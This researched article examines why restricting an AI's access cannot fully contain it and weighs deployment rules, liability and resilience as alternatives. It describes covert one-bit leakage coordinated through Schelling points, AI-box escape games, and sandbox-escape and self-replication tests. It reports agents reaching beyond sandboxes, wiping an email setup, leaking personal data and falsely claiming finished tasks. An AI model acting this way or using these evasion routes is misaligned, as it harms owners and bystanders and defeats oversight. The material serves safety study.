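# The limits of containing advanced AI by restricting its access, and the case for controlling outcomes

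## What containment means and what is proposed instead

Containment, in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), means keeping an AI system from causing harm by limiting what it can reach. A developer might run the system on a machine with no internet connection, keep it out of a customer database, or cap the money it can spend. Each restriction on tools, money, data, networks or computing infrastructure is an access limit. Engineers routinely set such limits for both ordinary software and AI, and hardly anyone proposes dropping them. The dispute is over how far they can prevent harm as AI systems grow more capable, and what else is needed. Critics propose rules on when and how companies deploy a system, liability for the harm it does, and making society better able to absorb failures.

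### What an AI agent can reach

A chatbot that only returns text can do little except through the person who reads it. An AI agent carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) includes in its definition that a language model determines which actions to take, how many and in what order during the task. This matters for setting limits because no programmer writes the sequence in advance, so nobody can check it in advance.

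*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs this cycle and operates the tools. Everything the agent can reach (its tools, its permissions and the other systems it can communicate with) makes up its "action space", and limiting access shrinks that space.

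In 2026 the range of actions open to an AI agent can be large. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) opens with examples of agents that issue customer refunds, book rooms, start financial transfers and set up cloud computing resources. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds agents with access to software repositories and physical robots. Many of the effects of these actions are hard to undo. An agent with access to money can make commitments on its owner's behalf. Access to infrastructure arguably matters more, since an agent that can rent computers can run further programs on them, including other agents.

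Security engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage a system could do with the access it has. An agent that can only read one calendar has a small blast radius, while one that can also use the company's bank account and send email in the company's name has a large one, even if it has never made a mistake. How often an agent must stop for human approval is usually called its autonomy, and this can differ greatly between two agents with the same access.

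Restricting access one step at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. The tasks behind *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* ran from a handful of steps to thousands, and what an agent retrieves early on shapes what it does later. Reading a customer's file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but sending an email with the file's contents in it is a leak. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* describes two agents making transfers from different accounts that belong to one team. If a single cap covers the whole team but each request is checked by itself, each transfer can pass before the other registers, and together they exceed the cap without either agent bypassing a control.

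### Two meanings of "restricting access"

People use "restricting access" for two largely unrelated policies. Containment limits what the AI can reach. The other policy limits who can use the AI, for example by vetting a company's customers or withholding a model from release. When governments and companies use this second policy to limit how many people have a dangerous capability, it is usually called nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy.

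Limits on what an AI system can reach and limits on who can use it can each exist without the other. A bank might let only three employees use an agent that can move any sum, and a free public chatbot might have no tools at all. Limits on reach are the main protection against a system that errs or misbehaves on its own, and they also restrict what a malicious user can do with it. Limits on users are aimed at malicious users and don't protect against an agent that goes wrong when its user is honest.

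The two policies are linked in the case of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or change them. Whoever runs such a model decides what it can reach, and the developer's own access limits, however good, do not bind them. A company that loses control over who holds a copy of a model therefore also loses control over what that copy can reach. But evidence about one policy does not carry over to the other. The theft of a model does not show whether a sealed test environment works, and a breach of that environment shows little about whether customer vetting works.

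### The history of "boxing"

Writers were arguing about whether people could confine a machine more intelligent than themselves long before AI agents existed. Butler Lampson's "confinement problem" of 1973 was an earlier, narrower version of the question in computer science. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine their results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

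Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. A year of the prisoner's thought takes the masters about half a minute. They can read very little in that time, so the prisoner's advantage is having months to think about each sentence they receive. The argument is only an analogy, and it assumes that the masters act on the advice.

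Vinge's second argument, about rules built into the machine's mind, has held up better than his first. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. The same reasoning applies to access limits if a rival sets looser ones, even when the AI is not superhuman.

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a game to test whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper, over a private text chat of at least two hours. Yudkowsky agreed to pay $10 if the gatekeeper refused to open the box in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. The rules barred real bribes and tricks, since the gatekeeper had to choose to release the AI. Both volunteers had been sure that no AI could persuade them,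 and both let it out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* Yudkowsky reports winning one and losing two of three later games, played for thousands of dollars. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin ran another 26 games, with no time limit and with people Corwin had approached, and the results were also mixed.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, few games were played, and no gatekeeper believed that giving in would lead to anything terrible. On the other hand, the "AI" was only a person. The games do show that someone's confidence that they could never be persuaded is poor evidence that they can't be. They also tested a weak arrangement, in which one gatekeeper had sole power over the box. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to try.

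The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asks how the builders of a system far more intelligent than any human could keep it from harming them. He divides the answers into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do, for instance by giving it modest goals or a procedure for working out what people would want of it.

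*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, lists the main forms of capability control. Boxing limits the system's contact with the outside world. Stunting keeps the system slow or short of information, and tripwires shut it down if it crosses a set limit. Bostrom also includes incentives, which means placing the system in surroundings that give it reason to cooperate. Containment as defined above is mostly boxing. Joe Carlsmith's later essay *Option control* sharpens the distinction by noting that an agent's options depend on both its environment and its capabilities, so one can work on either. Access limits change the environment, while the system's capabilities stay the same or grow.

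Bostrom argues that physical boxes are easy to build, combine with most other safeguards, and are unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. But he also points out that a perfectly sealed system is useless, so its owners open a channel to a person, whom the system might persuade or deceive. Nor can the builders be sure that they have found every other channel. Bostrom imagines a machine with no network connection that sends radio signals through the activity of its own circuits. A metal mesh would block the signals, but only if the builders anticipate the problem. Stunting a system presents a similar difficulty, because a system weak enough to be harmless may be too weak to be useful.

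More fundamentally, containing an AI gives people time but does not make it safe to release. Unless they intend to contain it forever, they will eventually depend on its goals. Bostrom therefore called capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" and looked to motivation selection for a lasting solution. *Superintelligence 13* adds a version of Vinge's worry, that a less careful group may overtake one that keeps its AI contained. The guide acknowledges that this could be too pessimistic, because a contained AI might be almost as useful as a free one or might help its owners reach a more stable position.

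Some readers thought Bostrom had made the problem seem harder than it is. Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, wanted more discussion of pulling the plug, at the power station if necessary. The technology writer Kevin Kelly saw an engineering problem that people would solve by noticing bad decisions and changing the algorithms. Both replies depend on someone noticing in time and still being able to act, and philosophy alone can't establish whether that would happen.

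Not everyone in the industry accepts Bostrom's order of priority. LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development* reports that in January 2026 Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, urged companies to put containment ahead of full alignment (making AI systems act reliably in people's interests). This reverses Bostrom's order but does not treat containment as sufficient. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* calls for both containment and alignment, "constantly, in perpetuity".

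### How strong is the claim?

"Access limits won't save us" can mean at least three things, and they need separate names:

- Insufficiency: access limits cannot prevent serious harm by themselves.
- Erosion: they protect less and less as AI systems improve and spread.
- Diversion: they draw money and attention away from measures that would do more good.

The claim that containment alone is not enough is the easiest to support and the least controversial. One serious failure of a well-built limit is strong evidence for it, and the incidents of 2026, in which agents got past the limits set for them, are directly relevant. Bostrom held this view, and Suleyman implies it by calling for alignment as well as containment.

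The same failure is weak evidence that limits are becoming less effective over time. To show that, one would want to compare weaker and stronger systems behind the same limits, or comparable limits over several years, and would have to account for the people who build the limits getting better at it too. The "spread" half of the claim needs different evidence, about how many copies of capable models run outside anyone's limits.

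The claim that containment diverts resources is harder still to establish, because it depends on what people would otherwise have done. It requires that a company or government that spent less on containment would spend the savings on something that works better. Bostrom had a related but milder worry that a box can create a false sense of security, and he thought people could avoid this danger by treating the box as an extra precaution. The fact that some burglars can pick any household lock does not show that locks are getting worse, or that the money would be better spent on insurance.

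### The alternatives, by when they act

Deployment control sets rules, before any harm occurs, on whether and when a company may put an AI system to use, who may have access to it, and what powers it may have. The rules can cover use inside the company that built the system, since its staff may work with a model well before any customer does. Deployment control overlaps somewhat with containment, because rules on a system's powers limit its reach. Suleyman has described containment and alignment as "red lines" for the release of superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, which makes containment one condition within a deployment rule. A deployment rule can also keep a system out of use entirely if no set of limits looks good enough.

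Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm as it unfolds and to recover from it. Examples include backups that an attacker cannot reach, payments that a bank can reverse, and a hospital that can treat patients with its computers down. Its great advantage is that it does not depend on anyone having contained the system, or even on knowing which system was at fault, so it offers some protection against models in the hands of people who follow no rules. However, some harm still gets through, and recovery is impossible where the damage is permanent.

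Outcome accountability means making someone answer for the harm a system causes, whatever access it had. The law can do this through negligence, which makes people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, or through strict liability, which makes them liable even if they were careful. Accountability also affects behavior before any harm occurs. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistaken transfers has a reason to test the agent, lower its spending cap, or not release it. This incentive is weaker if the company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes, or if nobody could trace the harm back to it.

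*Superintelligence 13* cites an older argument for this approach from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it matters more that AIs live under the institutions that keep the peace among people than that they have the right values. On this view, we trust our neighbours mostly because of those institutions. Bostrom worried that legal and economic sanctions depend on a balance of power and cannot restrain a system strong enough to ignore them. Holding companies liable partly solves this problem, because a court can still fine a company when it cannot punish its software. But liability would not work for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it or no court was left to hear the case.

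For smaller harms, accountability and access limits may work together. A company facing liability might well start by tightening an agent's permissions, because that is often the cheapest precaution available.

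## What theory says an access limit can guarantee

Tightening an agent's permissions can guarantee a limit on what the agent may send or spend. It is easy to mistake this for a guarantee about harm, which depends on further assumptions. Much of the theory of containment is about what those assumptions are and when they hold.

### Lampson's bill

The oldest of these arguments concerns ordinary software on a shared computer. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, much as a business today might process its tax records with an outside firm's software. Access controls can keep the program away from every file it does not need, but it still has to read the files it does need. Lampson asks whether the customer can stop it from passing their contents to the program's owner.

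The customer has to pay the owner, so the owner gets a copy of the bill. If the program calculates the bill, the amount can depend on the confidential data. Lampson thought a standard form of bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but getting it to zero would take much more. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. A bill for a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024 can therefore carry up to ten bits while looking like an ordinary price to the customer.

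Every access limit holds in this example. The bill is a permitted output, and the program's owner could not do business without it. Lampson also counted side effects, such as the load a program puts on a shared machine, as possible leaks. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such path in a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson still thought that confinement was possible. Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would be enough, but he considered it "quite impractical". He preferred masking, a rule under which the customer determines everything the service's owner will see. For example, the customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service can only accept it or turn down the job. Even that choice could leak one bit of information if the program makes it after reading the customer's data. Where full enforcement is too burdensome,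 Lampson's fallback is to tolerate some leakage but limit it.

Lampson also notes that when a program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong results as evidence to claim restitution, but a leak usually leaves no sign. People cannot sue over a leak they never discover, so for secrets it makes sense to rely more on prevention than on liability. The most dependable prevention is to withhold access to the file, which avoids all of Lampson's difficulties because a program cannot leak what it never received.

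### When one bit is enough

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a ceiling on leakage may hold and still not limit the harm. If the customer can check only that each bill looks plausible, the total leak can be as large as the most one bill can carry times the number of bills. People tend to assume that a small leak can do only a little harm, which is reasonable for an ordinary program because it would not single out damaging facts to leak. An AI agent may be able to work out which fact would do the most damage and reveal only that one.

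A loan application of about 1,000 characters of plain text contains 8,000 bits. If an agent leaks one bit that answers the question "will this applicant default?", the recipient learns what matters most to a lender, even though an auditor could truthfully report that 99.9875% of the file stayed confidential. The answer need not appear in the file, since the agent can infer it from the applicant's income, debts and payment history. Over 10,000 applications, the leak is 10,000 bits out of 80 million, which is still 0.0125%, and it gives the recipient a complete list of applicants sorted into good and bad risks.

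For this to work, the recipient has to know which question the bit answers. Schroeder de Witt explains that the two sides may not need to discuss it. Two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city but haven't agreed on a place will often both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Two agents with similar knowledge of the world might both assume that the obvious question about a loan file is whether the borrower will default, in which case agreeing on the question doesn't count against the ceiling.

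The step from "little can leak" to "little harm can follow" becomes valid again if any one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to reveal with the consequences in mind.
- The sender and the recipient lack the shared understanding they would need to settle on a damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to convey it.

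The first condition would be hard to rely on for an agent sold for its ability to reason and plan. The second is hard for a customer to check, and Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models reliably converged on the same conventions in coordination games.

Whether the third condition is realistic depends on the data. If half of all applicants default, conveying who will default takes one bit per file. If one in twenty does, it takes about 0.29 bits per file on average, because the answer is nearly always no. So the ceiling has to be very low. As stated, the condition also looks too weak, because a channel just under the ceiling could still reveal most of the defaulters. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt uses a stricter version that requires the channel to carry almost no information about the damaging fact.

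An ordinary cap on outgoing data works well when the harm from a leak depends on how much of the secret gets out. Someone who steals 1% of an unpublished novel has very little, and the same is probably true of someone who steals 1% of a large model's trained parameters. A cap may therefore protect a model better than it protects the people whose records the model reads.

The paper is a short conceptual argument with no experiments of its own. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that specialists already knew the size of a leak may not match the damage it does. The paper adds that the agents themselves choose what to leak. The evidence that today's agents could do this in realistic settings is preliminary. The threat also requires a recipient who wants the secret and an agent inclined to help. An agent without that inclination poses much less of a problem, so the argument returns to Bostrom's view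 that people will eventually depend on what the system is trying to do.

Schroeder de Witt also argues that the problem gets worse as agents improve, which would support the claim of erosion. Better AI also improves monitors. The counterargument is that better monitoring mainly reduces how much leaks, while better agents become more skilled at choosing what to leak, and that choice causes the damage. This trend is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly monitoring or the agents' skill at choosing improves.

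The practical advice is to design systems so that any remaining leaks cannot cause unacceptable harm. In the loan example, a rule against other lenders using the leaked information might protect applicants even if the leak continued. Schroeder de Witt admits that access controls are well developed, but that it is far less clear what tools could govern the shared understanding between agents.

### The proof that containment is incomputable

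*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical proof, but the theorem is narrower than the title suggests. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable if some procedure stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a procedure would examine each program and its input, predict the consequences, and decide whether the program may run, which is quite different from limiting what a machine can reach.

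The proof rests on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can take any program and any input and always say correctly whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve this unsolvable problem:

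1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and input, always finishes, and always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I, where you want to know whether T stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
4. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops.
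5. Ask the checker about the new program. Its answer tells you whether T stops.
6. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action.

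The proof depends on isolation. Step 4 works only if running T harms nobody, and the stated reason it harms nobody is that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) is isolated from the external world. Because the theorem assumes isolation, it can hardly show that isolation fails, but it does show that no universal test can decide when lifting the isolation would be safe.

The theorem also leaves open whether people can check a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes this objection by pointing out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have formally verified an operating system, and developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

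Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted that way. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary either. This seems to be the main disagreement, and computability theory cannot settle it. Both sides accept that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

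A "busy beaver" is, roughly, the very simple program of a given size that does the most before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers as one illustration of their proof, noting that about 40 cases remained unresolved for programs with five internal states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since resolved them by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 such programs stops. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps, and a computer has checked the paper's proof. People can therefore settle a very large number of cases even where no general method exists. But this was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, the programs are far simpler than any AI system, and the methods have to become more complex without limit as programs grow.

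A different objection concerns the definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that two programs can give identical outputs while only one of them exposes a secret as it runs. If containment covers how a program works as well as what it outputs, Rice's theorem does not apply, and whether containment is decidable remains an open question. Fox still suspects that it is undecidable, partly because of Yudkowsky's box games, which are weak evidence for a claim about computability.

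The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong, so another way around it is to err on the side of caution. A filter that blocks every action it cannot show to be safe may block many harmless ones, but it need not let a harmful one through. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe stock answer. This works for any model that is certain to stop, which a fixed limit on the number of steps can ensure.

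The filter's reliability depends on its judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also warn that approving single outputs does not show that an agent working in a loop is safe, since harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence.

A filter that clears only what it can prove harmless would probably refuse too much, so designers let it estimate whether an action is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the error rate could then be arbitrarily small, though never zero. Suppose a filter wrongly clears one action in a million and judges a million actions a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. The harm from an error depends on how much damage a single action can do, so there is good reason to limit that damage even with an excellent filter. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy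 (2020) argues that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake. Liability and resilience also fail that standard, so it gives no reason to prefer them to access limits.

Finally, Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check every state a machine can be in. But Melo and colleagues note that a single megabit of memory allows 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. They suggest 2 to the power of 80, about a trillion trillion, as the scale of a manageable check. The objection that real computers are finite is therefore correct, but it has little practical use without a more efficient method than checking every state.

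Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds that a check on one fixed system may not last if the system can rewrite itself. No general algorithm can determine in advance whether a checked property will survive the next change. The system's owners could stop it after every change and check again, which would cause delay, or permit only a small set of changes, which would rule out some improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that no universal theorem can establish whether a particular system will ever lose the property in this way.

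### Harm through people

An AI can cause harm without having tools. A nurse might give the wrong dose because a chatbot stated it confidently, or an engineer might install a faulty repair that a model suggested. In both cases the AI stays within its limits, but a person with much wider access acts on its answer. The AI's effects can therefore extend to anything that the people who act on its answers have permission to do.

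Researchers have long studied the "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, concludes that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges". The familiar worry is persuasion, and experiments are needed to show how persuasive AI systems are. But simple errors can do harm even without persuasion.

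One proposed remedy is to allow only yes-or-no answers. This leaves much less room for manipulation, but a lot can still depend on one bit, as in the loan file. A wrong answer to "Is this bridge safe to reopen?" could kill people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy, and treats access as one factor among several. Blocking one route to a catastrophe reduces the risk from that route, but we learn little about the total risk until we examine the others. Limiting an agent's tools helps against misuse because it leaves the user with more of the work, but it doesn't help much when the answer itself is dangerous.

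### A purchasing agent with $500 a day

Suppose an events company gives an agent a payment account with a cap of $500 a day, and the cap never fails. If the agent spends the full amount on useless name badges every day for 30 days, the company loses $15,000. The cap guarantees that the agent can't spend more than that from the account over those 30 days, so the company can budget for the loss.

Suppose the agent reserves 80 hotel rooms at $150 each, with free cancellation, and cancels them on the day of the event. The agent spends nothing, but the hotel loses $12,000 if it cannot resell the rooms. On another day the agent buys a $60 heater from an unreliable seller, and the heater starts a fire that does $300,000 of damage to a neighbouring building. The damage is 5,000 times what the agent spent, and the agent used less than an eighth of its allowance that day.

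The cap bounds what the agent spends. It would bound other people's losses only if there were a maximum harm each dollar could do and actions that cost nothing were harmless, and neither is true here. A lower cap probably does reduce harm to outsiders on average, since many damaging actions cost money, but the company cannot promise the hotel that it will.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states as a general condition that isolating an agent "is only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that every effect that matters has to pass through something that can block it. The payment system mediates only payments, so it can't block reservations, promises made by email, or what a heater does after delivery.

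The company could add a list of approved sellers, a limit on reservations and human approval for every email. These would help, and the list of sellers might well have prevented the fire, but each would make the agent less useful. An agent allowed only to reorder the same goods from the same suppliers is not much better than a standing order.

The company picked $500 because it could afford to lose that much, and the hotel had no say. Unless the hotel can recover its loss, the company has little financial reason to pay for limits that protect the hotel. This may be the strongest theoretical argument for holding companies accountable for outcomes, because it applies even when every access limit works perfectly.

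### What strict isolation can do

Defenders of access limits can fairly reply that the limits in these examples are loose. A machine with no outputs can't leak information, order heaters or give advice that people act on. Lampson's rule of total isolation is sufficient, though inconvenient. But as Bostrom noted, a perfectly sealed box isn't useful. The interesting cases are between loose limits and total isolation, where people settle for a little usefulness in return for a lot of safety.

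How strict the isolation must be depends on how capable the contained system is. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) reserves the term "heavy containment" for designs with strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing could get around them. That is the right standard if a superintelligent system would find any flaw, but meeting it greatly reduces performance and functionality. "Light containment" would probably not hold a superintelligence, but it reduces the risk from weaker systems. It could also help a research group that only needs to contain a system until the group realizes what it has built.

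Testing is probably the best use of strict isolation. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats a container mainly as a place to study a system before anyone uses it. Testers lose relatively little by sealing the system in, because they want to learn about it and do not need it to serve customers. They still face Bostrom's problem when the tests end and someone has to decide whether to release the system.

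Isolation also limits an AI's usefulness less when people can check its answers without trusting it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme in which the AI must attach a formal proof of safety to each action. Checking the proof is quick, but the AI cannot take a safe action if the proof is too complex. A sealed system that returned only mathematical proofs, for a separate program to verify, could be valuable at fairly low risk. Few of the jobs that companies want agents to do can be checked this way.

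For everyday agents, isolation can add only modest overhead. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party components apart and lets them interact only through interfaces that require permission. IsolateGPT added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. Another design groups an agent's actions into reversible units. In its developers' own evaluation, it intercepted every high-risk command and undid every action it tried to reverse.

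These results support the defenders, with two qualifications. Overhead measures the slowdown on jobs the agent can still do, but leaves out the jobs it can no longer do. Restoring a computer's files also doesn't undo harm outside the computer, such as the hotel's lost night.

*SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents run them with no sandbox (an isolated environment for untrusted programs). Companies that sell agents also have commercial reasons to grant them more access, so the limits in everyday use may be much looser than those with theoretical guarantees.

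## Experiments on agents under limits and on persuasion

How much a loose limit matters depends partly on what an agent does when it finds a gap. Experimenters can study this by leaving a gap on purpose and observing the agent.

### Sandboxes with a gap in them

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a test called Siren to measure whether AI agents escape their sandboxes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that each model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. According to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), the bait is a credential, a file or a service resembling the internet. Anthropic combined 26 sandboxes with various tasks and pressures to make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, and did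 not tell the models in any of them that they could leave. It ran six Claude models through the scenarios without the safeguards in its released products.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent models reached outside in "a fifth to a third of cases". Faisal gives the range as 21% to 32% for the four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models).

Reaching outside is not necessarily harmful. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, explains that Anthropic separately counted attempts to reach outside, use of what the model found there, and "misaligned use", meaning use that the model had no reasonable grounds to think the task allowed. The four newest models showed misaligned use in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test, according to Anthropic's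 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

This comes close to testing the erosion claim because it compares older and newer models behind the same limits, and the newer models behaved much better. But Siren supplies the gap, so it provides little evidence about whether newer models are better at finding gaps in a sound sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani expect that they will be, and that they could do more serious things once outside. Anthropic has not fully worked out why the newer models behave better, though 杨 reports that its researchers think training on boundaries may have helped. If so, the improvement came from what Bostrom called motivation selection, not from stronger limits.

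Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and gave them six rules, including one to stop and speak up if the task needed something they had not been given. Faisal reports that these instructions made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. 杨 puts the remaining rate for the four newest models at about 2% or less, a cut of at least 90%, so the smaller reductions must have come from the older models.

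Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Many of the cases in which models reached outside therefore seem to have come from instructions that partly encouraged it. When Anthropic combined the rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios.

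Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall", but the experiment can't show that, because every sandbox it tested had been weakened. Anthropic says that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws. It also relied on containment to run the experiment safely, by placing the weakened sandboxes inside a stronger one.

*RecreationWorld* (2026) provides some evidence about other companies' models. In its benchmark, an agent has to work out how a program behaves by using it through its graphical interface, but agents repeatedly tried to reach the network or protected files instead. GLM-5.3 made the most attempts in every category, while GPT-6 Astra came second for network attempts and last for protected files. The counts include failed attempts, so they do not show that any agent succeeded. *RecreationWorld* concludes that keeping agents away from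 prohibited resources requires access controls and auditing as well as instructions. Siren's remaining few per cent also support this conclusion.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Siren's models faced temptation but no hostile people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents wide access and invited people to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account, a place in a group chat and permission to run commands freely. Each also had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to cause trouble.

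In one case, someone other than the owner emailed an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. It had first asked for confirmation from the person making the request rather than from the owner. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's site.

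The same agent gave 124 email records to someone who had no right to them. A second agent disclosed the Social Security number, bank details and medical information of its owner, a person the researchers had invented for the test. Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days, at their owners' expense.

The agents could do all of this without leaving their sandboxes. The isolation kept them away from the researchers' personal computers, but it could not protect people whose messages were in a mailbox an agent had permission to read. As in the earlier hotel example, the limits protected someone else.

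The agents also refused some requests. One would not forge the sender of an email, however harmless the researcher made the exercise sound. Another would not alter stored records, although it was technically able to. Two agents discussed a researcher's requests, and the one that had complied decided to be more careful.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example. They did not estimate how often the failures happen, and their eleven cases cannot be used to calculate a rate because they were chosen. OpenClaw was at an early stage, and better engineering would probably prevent some of the failures. Others may be harder to fix because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same stream, and it has no dependable way to tell which has authority.

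The lost email setup is a good test for outcome accountability. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the framework that allowed unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open. The agent can't pay for the loss, which leaves four candidates, each of which could have prevented it. The person who made the request is the easiest to blame because they approved the deletion twice, but they might be anonymous or in another country. The owner would then bear the loss unless one of the companies had to share it.

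Someone has to establish what happened before anyone can be held liable. In several cases the agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so an agent's own account is poor evidence. The agents also could not reliably verify who was giving them orders. Assigning liability therefore depends on records that the agent does not write and a way to trace each instruction to a person.

### Acquiring money and machines

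The purchasing agent's $500 cap applied to one account. An agent that can get money elsewhere can spend more than the cap, and an agent that can get other computers may be able to act outside the limits on its original machine.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began systematically measuring the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there, using a benchmark called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best-performing models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money. They had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

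Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models' success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests used simplified, controlled environments, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions then. It had no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to replicate. It also says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in practice.

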